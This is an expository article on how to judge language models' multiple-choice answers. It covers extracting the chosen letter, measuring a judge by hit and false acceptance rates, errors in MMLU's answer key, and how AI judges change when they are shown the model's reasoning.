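# Judging multiple-choice answers from the letter alone or from the full response

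## What the judge sees and what is cut away

AI developers use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam questions with an answer key, to measure what a language model can do. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used. Students collected its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version with up to ten options per question.

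In a benchmark, an answer key shows whether the chosen letter is right. Outside a benchmark there is usually no key, so a judge has to decide whether to accept the model's answer. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Each of these judges can use the chosen letter alone or the letter and the text that came with it.

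Hendrycks and colleagues give an example MMLU question that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B. The table below shows how a present-day model might respond and which parts of the response remain after each kind of cut. The judge always sees the question and its options, so a judge who receives only "B" can still see that B stands for 76.

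| Part of the response | Text | Full response | Hidden reasoning removed | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, often hidden from the user | 100 − 25 is 75. Both ends count, so add one. 76, option B. | yes | no | no |
| Answer | B | yes | yes | yes |
| Explanation | The list includes both 25 and 100, so it has 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 numbers. | yes | yes | no |

Suppose instead that the model fails to count both ends and answers A. A judge with the full response can find the mistake in the line "100 − 25 = 75", but a judge with only the letter has to do the counting.

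### Four ways to get a bare letter

Experimenters obtain bare letters by several procedures, and the results of one do not carry over to another.

In direct answering, the experimenter tells the model to give a letter without writing any reasoning first. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. Because the model never writes any reasoning, this procedure changes what it computes and sometimes which letter it gives. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 19 points higher on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned first, but only 1.5 points higher on MMLU. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that the small open model LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% with direct answering and 69% with reasoning across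 25 other tasks.

Cutting a finished response down to its letter is different because the model still reasons, answers and explains as usual. The experimenter deletes everything but the letter afterwards, which doesn't change whether the letter is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, write the model's output for a question q as a pair (r, a) of reasoning and answer, and compare the judge's verdicts J(q, a) and J(q, a, r). Because a is the same in both, they can attribute a systematic difference between the verdicts to the judge seeing r.

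An experimenter can also remove only the hidden reasoning by deleting the text between the tags that mark it, leaving whatever a user would see. Tu and colleagues did this, but they had asked for answers of "one or few words", so little besides the answer was left and the cut amounted to an answer-only format. If the same cut were made to an MMLU response with a visible explanation, the judge would still read an argument for the answer.

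The last procedure is to force a letter by writing it into the model's turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) inserted each of the four letters in turn after 400 MMLU questions, which gave 1,600 responses, three quarters of them wrong by construction. After each response, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. This method supplies right and wrong answers to the same question at the same place in the text, which free answering rarely does. The drawback is that the model is processing a choice it may never have made, and its activations at the letter reflect that.

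When the judge reads text, cutting the response changes only what the judge reads. Probes need more care, because a model's activations at any word depend on all the text before it. A probe that reads the activations at "B" in the original response therefore still receives traces of the reasoning. To remove them, the experimenter has to run only the question and the letter through the model. This is the same procedure as forcing a letter, except that the model did choose this one.

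### What "knows the answer" can mean

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires, and the disagreement extends to machines. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) translates five philosophical definitions into conditions on a language model and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who favoured different definitions. Judging multiple-choice answers requires distinguishing four senses of knowledge.

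The simplest standard is that the model gets the question right reliably, on repeated attempts, in other wordings, and with the options in another order. One correct letter is weak evidence of this because a guess is right one time in four. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives, which here are the other options. Their strictest version also requires the model to believe whatever follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. A model that answers 76 both for the list above and for the list from 25 to 99 would fail this version.

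A model may also know the answer in the sense that it could justify it. On this definition, the answer must be true, the model must believe it, and there must be a rationale for it that others can inspect. An explanation can show a rationale, which a letter alone cannot, but the model may have written the explanation after settling on the letter. In that case, the explanation justifies the answer without being the reason for it. A model may also state a rule without using it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could complete a recital of the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

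In a third sense, the model's activations carry the answer, whatever it writes. Mehrafarin and Konstas altered one internal state of LLaMA 3.1 8B just before it answered directly, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, well above what it had achieved with reasoning. But they built a separate adjustment for each question from internal states sorted by whether each had led to the correct answer. The answer key therefore helped to find the adjustment, which makes the result weaker evidence of knowledge than the gain suggests. They showed that a short route to the right answer exists inside the model, but not whether the model could find it unaided.

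Finally, the model may believe its answer, whether or not it is true. Researchers usually measure this by self-judgement, which means asking the model whether its answer is correct. Lu combines self-judgement with actual correctness to get four groups: right and endorsed, right and rejected, wrong and endorsed, and wrong and rejected. A model that answers 75 and judges it correct belongs in the third group. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly could land in the fourth, because it could give a letter it would reject.

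### Measuring a judge

A judge who accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistake, so describing the judge takes two numbers. The hit rate h is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference, J = h − f, measures discrimination. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one who accepts wrong answers more often. Statisticians call it Youden's J, and it comes from the evaluation of medical tests.

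Published error figures do not always use these denominators. Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. In one condition, the small model Qwen3-8B judged short factual answers without seeing any reasoning, and wrongly accepted answers made up 38.2% of the total. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, f is 38.2 / 76.8, or about 0.50. The judge also rejected correct answers that made up 3.6% of the total. Since 23.2% of the answers were correct, h is 1 − 3.6 / 23.2, or about 0.84, and J is about 0.35.

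Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the material. If a is the share of correct answers among those under judgement, then

accuracy = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − f).

A judge who accepts everything has h = f = 1 and J = 0, but still has accuracy a. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety screening in which 8.3% of responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and raised false alarms on 15% of the other responses (J = 0.61). Another caught 57%, with false alarms on 8% (J = 0.49). The second judge had higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most responses were harmless.

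By the same formula, showing a judge the reasoning raises its accuracy only if a·Δh exceeds (1 − a)·Δf, where Δh and Δf are the resulting changes in the two rates. Suppose the reasoning makes a judge accept more answers, both correct and wrong, so that h rises by 0.10 and f by 0.30. If 80% of the answers are correct, accuracy gains 8 points on the correct ones and loses 6 on the wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points. If half are correct, accuracy falls by 10 points. J falls by 0.20 in both cases. Comparing the two formats on easy questions, where most answers are correct, can therefore make a judge look better when it has become more credulous.

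Collot and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer J. When a judge is used to estimate how often a model is right, its estimate is h·x + f·(1 − x), where x is the true share. If h and f are the same for two models, the estimated difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J. With J = 0.60, a true gap of ten points is estimated as six.

Some judges and most probes return a score instead of a verdict. The usual measure is then AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means negative cases tend to score above positive ones. Each cut-off turns the scores into verdicts with their own h, f and J. AUROC covers all possible cut-offs, so a judge can have a good AUROC and a poor J if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

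### Judging a letter by answering the question

The obvious method for a judge that sees only a letter is to answer the question itself and check whether the letters match. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this on MMLU by using one model's letters in place of the answer key.

Suppose an answering model is right on 80% of questions, a judge would be right on 70%, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. When the answer is correct, the judge matches it whenever the judge is also correct, so h = 0.70. When the answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only by making a mistake (probability 0.30) and choosing the same wrong letter (probability 1/3), so f = 0.10. J is therefore 0.60, and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 74%.

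Accepting every answer would have scored 80%. Under these assumptions, the judge would have to answer about 77% of the questions correctly itself before its verdicts beat that score. Its verdicts are still informative, because it accepts 58% of the answers and nearly 97% of those are correct. Its rejections are much less useful, since 57% of the rejected answers are also correct. Using the acceptance rate to estimate the answering model's accuracy would give 58% instead of 80%. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency in real data, where judges understated the accuracy of models better than themselves and overstated that of weaker ones.

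The assumption of independence is generous. In the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions, Kim and colleagues found that two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong letter about 60% of the time, where chance would give a third. Models also tend to fail on the same questions. How often two models err together follows from their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors, by an identity that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models judging true-or-false claims:

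P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

A plausible value for ρ is 0.21, the average that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured among ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. With error rates of 0.20 and 0.30, both models are then wrong on 9.8% of questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. With the 60% match on wrong letters, f is about 0.30. The table compares this case with the independent one and with a judge that accepts half of the answering model's wrong answers because it would have given the same ones.

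| Judge | h | f | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
| Matches letters, independent errors | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 74% |
| Matches letters, ρ = 0.21 and 60% match on wrong letters | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Matches letters, shares half of the errors | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 66% |

Between the second row and the third, the judge becomes three times as likely to pass a wrong answer, but its accuracy stays the same. The last row keeps h at 0.70, so the judge is right on at most 66% of questions. If it were still right on 70%, h would have to be at least 0.75, and J would be between 0.25 and about 0.38, still far below 0.60.

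Adding judges or mixing suppliers recovers only part of the loss. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues, who trained probes on 15 open models, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

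## Scoring the letter against an answer key

Benchmarks usually don't need a judge, because a program extracts the letter from the model's response and compares it with the answer key, ignoring everything else the model wrote. An answer scored as wrong may still be right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, separates true model errors from grader errors, in which the program fails to recognise a correct answer, and benchmark errors, in which the question or its key is defective. A correct score can also mislead, since the model may have reached the letter by elimination or bad reasoning.

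### Finding the letter

Extracting the chosen letter is easy when the response is a single letter and harder when the model reasons for several paragraphs first. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods. Pattern matching searches the text for phrases such as "Answer: B" or "the correct answer is (B)". Molfese and colleagues wrote 18 such patterns, tried them in order and kept the first match. Scoring by option probabilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for the original MMLU, takes the model's most probable letter straight after the question, so it does not work when the model reasons first. An extractor model reads the question, the options and the response, and returns the letter the response settles on. Molfese and colleagues used two versions of xFinder, a model trained for this task.

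They ran eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had re-checked. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded the intended letter, or noted that there was no valid one. The table gives each method's agreement with these readings as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. The last row shows the readers' agreement with each other.

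| Method | No format instruction | Reasoning first | Fixed answer format | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | n/a | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

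The methods nearly agree when the prompt fixes the answer format but disagree more when the model writes freely, enough to reverse an experiment's conclusion. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its measured accuracy fell from 55.2% to 53.0% with pattern matching but rose from 57.1% to 58.0% with xFinder.

The readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses, and half of these came from the 250 in which the model reasoned first. The most common cause was a contradiction between the reasoning and the final answer. Asked where most Venus figurines have been found, one model argued for Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The readers rejected such responses, but xFinder tended to return a letter. Molfese and colleagues created 1,000 more contradictory responses by having another model swap the final answer, and the larger xFinder marked only 1.9% as invalid. It also sometimes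 answered the question itself. When given text that listed the options and mentioned that one was correct without naming it, it still returned a letter for 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68% of those letters were right. When the letter is right, the model under test gets credit for an answer it didn't give.

Benchmarks also differ in how they handle failed extraction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counted responses without a readable letter as wrong, although most of them had hit a limit of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) passed unreadable answers to a second model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 34 unreadable answers to their 137 questions about English. It scores 92.2% if these are left out and 94.2% if the second model recovers them,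 but would score 69.3% if they counted as wrong. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scores 53.6%, 48.9% and 38.0% under the same three rules. The gap between Claude and Qwen thus ranges from 31 to 45 points, depending on the rule.

### Graders that accept too much

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) compared a strict and a lenient scoring program on 100 Turkish exam questions with ten options each. The strict program accepted only a letter in one of a few set formats or the exact wording of an option. The lenient program could fall back on choosing the option closest in meaning to the response, so it could mark a response correct even if the letter was wrong. Across 22 models, the lenient scores were 2 to 13 points higher than the strict ones, with an average difference of 5.6 points. Strict scores ranged from 8% to 65%, so the extra points could be a large part of a weak model's lenient score.

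An AI judge can accept too many wrong answers even when it has the key. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten open models answer MMLU questions in six languages, giving a letter and then a brief justification. They planned to score the answers with M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge that was given the reference answer with each response. In a sample of about 300 responses, the judge accepted 66.0% and human reviewers accepted 37.9%. The published agreement figures imply a hit rate of about 0.97 and a false acceptance rate of about 0.47, so J was only about 0.49. Scored by this judge, the models would have been 3.8 points less accurate on Hindi questions than on English ones, compared with 19.8 points less under exact letter matching.

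Yeom and colleagues therefore switched to exact matching, which agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option on 98.1% of responses. It agreed with their overall verdict on only 85.6%, mainly because the reviewers rejected responses that gave the right letter but a wrong justification. By these figures, the reviewers rejected roughly a quarter of the responses with the right letter. The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and many answered in a language other than English, so the share may be lower for leading models.

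### Answering without the question

A model can often pick the right letter without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options and told them to use any strategy necessary. The options came from 1,000 questions in each of the benchmarks MMLU, ARC (grade-school science) and SuperGPQA (graduate level). Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning.

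Every model scored well above chance. Among the six models with tabulated MMLU scores, accuracy after reasoning ranged from 39% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 49% for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 15 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was visible. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason improved accuracy little.

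Models can also be trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to do this. It reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, and options written by a model seem easier to tell from the original ones.

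These results change how much knowledge a score implies. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks the right letter on a share c of the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)c. A score of 80% means that k is 73% if c is 0.25, but only 64% if c is 0.45. The calculation assumes that a model that picks the right letter without seeing the question isn't using knowledge, which Balepur and colleagues dispute.

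To see how the models chose answers without seeing the question, the researchers classified the strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC and repeated the exercise on MMLU. Some strategies were shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, or tried to work out the missing question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When a model guessed at the question and picked the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

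Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because recalling facts and eliminating false options are skills the test is meant to measure. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose, although it passed some basic checks. In one, GPT-5 used the reasoning to correctly identify the model's chosen letter more than 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. A model that can use shallow cues does not necessarily rely on them when it has the question. When models were given the complete question, such cues usually appeared in their reasoning after they had solved the problem.

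A model can choose the correct letter by ruling out the other three options, so a correct letter doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer itself.

### Requiring valid reasoning

One remedy is to give credit only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* applied a two-stage test to 21 models from three families. A model had to choose the correct option and also justify its verdict on every option. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and from a set of 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the final answer was scored.

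Part of such a drop comes from the rule itself, because each option the model must justify is another chance to fail. A model that chose every letter correctly and justified each of four options soundly 95% of the time would score only 81% if its mistakes were independent. This does not explain the largest drops in the range unless the justifications were much less reliable. Such a score also includes any errors made in grading the reasoning, whereas comparing two letters takes little judgment.

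A defender of ordinary scoring can reply that a right answer with flawed reasoning is still right. The task was to give an answer, and a user who needs only that is no worse off. The explanation alone may also be at fault, especially when the model writes it after the letter, as in the experiment by Yeom and colleagues.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to know something. Those who require valid reasoning think a model must be able to justify its answer. The reply relies on the idea that a model knows what it reliably gets right, so flawed reasoning matters only if it predicts wrong answers elsewhere, which it sometimes does. For example, a model asked how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100 could count the 38 even numbers and double them to get 76, which is correct. The same method gives 74 for the numbers from 25 to 99, but the right answer is 75. The key gives full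 credit for 76, while anyone who reads the reasoning can predict the mistake on the second question. So even someone who cares only about reliability has a reason to look at the reasoning, unless the benchmark includes enough variants of each question to expose the bad method.

### Matching free answers to the key

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options instead. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the key. This is usually easier than judging without the key, because the second model does not have to work out whether the answer is true.

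They first tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that program, measured by Scott's π, another chance-corrected index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Way of scoring | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
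| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without the key | 0.72 |
| Model must call each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Qwen2.5-7B attempted each problem once with the options and once without them, and the results often differed. In 85% of those cases, it was right with the options and wrong without them. The low figure for multiple choice does not mean that a program misread the letters.

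People graded 800 free-form answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The best models at matching answers to the key agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. However, the graders also compared each answer with the key, because the questions were too specialised for them to judge directly. This shows that a model can apply a key as people do, but it does not show whether the key is right.

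Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of models on both benchmarks. It also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. The main drawback is that many questions make no sense without their options or have several acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers.

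Hiding the options while a model reasons may be enough to make its letter score a good guide to its free-answer score. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 25 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to give a free answer. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-answer scores. Graders can still simply compare letters under this procedure, although a reasoning model may start reasoning again once it sees the options.

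Both proposals make the test harder to pass by elimination, but they still score only the final answer. A model that doubles the even numbers would get full credit for answering 76 under either.

### Errors in the key

All these methods rely on the key, and MMLU's key has known errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Different faults have different effects on a model that knows the subject.

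| Fault | Share of MMLU | Effect on a model that knows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 1.42% | its correct answer scores as wrong |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | its answer may differ from the key |
| No correct option | 0.62% | it has no correct letter to give |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | the result depends on how it reads the question |

Such a model would score about 98.6% if it were marked wrong only on the questions with a wrong key, and 93.5% if it were marked wrong on every faulty question. Small differences between models' scores in this range can't show which model knows more. A score above 98.6% would suggest that a model had memorised some of the wrong keys.

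The share of faulty questions also varies by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 had the wrong key. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and the model moved from 16th place to first.

The 2024 estimate remains the standard one, and *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, still cites it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) gives a similar rate of 6.25%, but takes it from the same expert annotations, so it is not independent confirmation. Automatic checks are not yet a substitute for expert annotation. The signals tested in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found between two and four of the nine faulty questions in a sample of 373. Errors can also carry over into new benchmarks because developers reuse old questions and their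 keys, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

Adding answer options to a benchmark can introduce faults. For Turkish MMLU Pro, Bayram added five options from other questions to each question's original five. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It missed 115 questions that it had previously got right, and chose a borrowed option on 102 of them. Accuracy fell 24.4 points on questions flagged as negative and 5.9 points on the rest. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, a borrowed option can easily be a second correct answer.

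When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer defended each key that Claude challenged. On 94 questions, all 12 tested models missed the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same other option. The challenge to the key succeeded on 59 of these. Removing all 125 questions with a successful challenge raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to choose the same wrong letter on MMLU. Wrong keys may explain part of this tendency, because two models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key are counted as sharing an error.

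Errors in the answer key distort tests of a judge most when the answering model is strong. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and 1.42% of the keys are wrong, regardless of difficulty. About 11% of the answers that don't match the key are then correct. A perfect judge would accept them, so its measured false acceptance rate would be 0.11 and its J about 0.89. If the model is right on 97% of questions, the perfect judge's measured false acceptance rate rises to 0.32 and its J falls to about 0.68.

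## AI judges shown the answer alone or with its reasoning

An AI judge without an answer key has more information when it sees the full response. A judge that used the extra text well would never do worse with it, since the judge could always ignore it. Tu and colleagues tested whether real judges benefit from the extra text.

Their answers came from three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. They used ten judges, classing GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong and seven smaller open models as weak. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that must be combined), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Each judge saw an answer once with the reasoning and once without it. The judge had to reply with only the word "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct,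 and "uncertain" otherwise. A rejection can therefore mean only that the judge had doubts, and the judges could not write out any checks before giving a verdict.

One of the questions was when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. In its reasoning, the model noted that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, then chose 1958 as the commonly accepted date. The mention of 1957 could warn a careful judge that 1958 may be wrong, but a careless judge could take the whole passage as evidence of thorough work.

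### Short factual questions

On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. The table shows how seven of the judges changed when they also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues report agreement with the truth but not h, f or J, so those values were converted from their published error shares, as in the earlier Qwen3-8B example.

| Judge | Agreement | Hit rate h | False acceptance rate f | J |
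|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 0.84 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% → 28.4% | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.19 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.23 | 0.46 → 0.52 |
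| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 0.91 → 0.56 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Seeing the reasoning made the weak judges more likely to accept wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B saw only the answers, it correctly rejected about half of the wrong ones. After reading the reasoning, it accepted 88% of the wrong answers it had rejected. Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers here, but the other weak judges also accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning.

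Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to catch errors. The agreement figures support this, but J is less favourable. With the reasoning, Claude accepted only 29 of the 384 wrong answers, down from 110 without it, but it also accepted fewer of the 116 correct answers, down from 105 to 65. It gained 81 correct verdicts and lost 40, which raised its agreement by 8 points because most answers were wrong. If more than about 38% of the answers had been right, the same changes in h and f would have lowered its agreement.

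Some users who can easily discard an answer and ask for another would still prefer the stricter Claude, because the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 49% to 69%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the ten judges whose J rose, and with only 116 correct answers, the rise of 0.05 could easily be chance. On HotpotQA, J fell for all nine judges whose published figures are consistent, including GPT-4o (from 0.58 to 0.47) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (from 0.47 to 0.25).

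A judge can also be good at judging bare answers but poor at resisting bad reasoning. GLM-4-Z1-32B, one of the weak judges, had the highest agreement of the ten judges when it saw only the answers, but its J halved when it also saw the reasoning. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a related difference with claims about Covid and climate. GPT-4o judged more accurately when a stronger model advised it and less accurately when a weaker one did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B was equally receptive to both.

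### Mathematics

On easy questions, where most answers are correct, a judge's agreement can rise while it gets worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the GSM8K problems correctly. With the reasoning shown, its agreement as a judge of its own answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but J fell from 0.36 to 0.13. It went from accepting 76% of the correct answers to nearly all of them, and from accepting 12 of the 30 wrong answers to 26. Accepting every answer would have given 94.0% agreement. The J values are rough because there were only 30 wrong answers, but the rise from 12 to 26 is large.

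The judges had a low hit rate when they weren't shown the reasoning because checking a bare number requires solving the problem, and they had to do that without writing anything down. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), verifiers did slightly worse than guessing when asked whether a proposed GSM8K answer was correct, with a mean AUROC of 0.463.

For a fairer test, Tu and colleagues used 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to MATH500, so a judge couldn't raise its agreement just by accepting or rejecting more answers. When the judges were also shown the reasoning, Qwen3-14B's J fell from 0.60 to 0.13 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B's J rose instead, from 0.06 to 0.27. Without the reasoning, it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so its J had little room to fall.

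DeepSeek-V3.1 reached a J of only 0.17 on this set without the reasoning, well below Qwen3-14B, which Tu and colleagues classed as a weak judge. They based that classification partly on how well the judges answered Natural Questions, and it does not carry over to judging mathematics.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

The difference between strong and weak judges nearly disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample. The table compares J for its answers and Qwen3-8B's, again calculated from the published error shares.

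| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.51 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.57 → 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.77 → 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.80 → 0.15 |

Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 63% when it also saw the reasoning. Its agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%. Both judged the same answers well without the reasoning, so the errors were not too obscure for them to catch.

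Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this. Work on judges that always see the full solution supports the idea. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions and write out their own reasoning before each verdict. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and their early mistakes more often led to a solution that was consistent throughout.

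However, the effect did not grow steadily with the strength of the answering model. When Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B answered the Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's J by less than 0.03. J collapsed only when DeepSeek answered, and with only one such model, it is hard to tell whether the cause was its general ability or something particular to its style.

### Judging one's own answer

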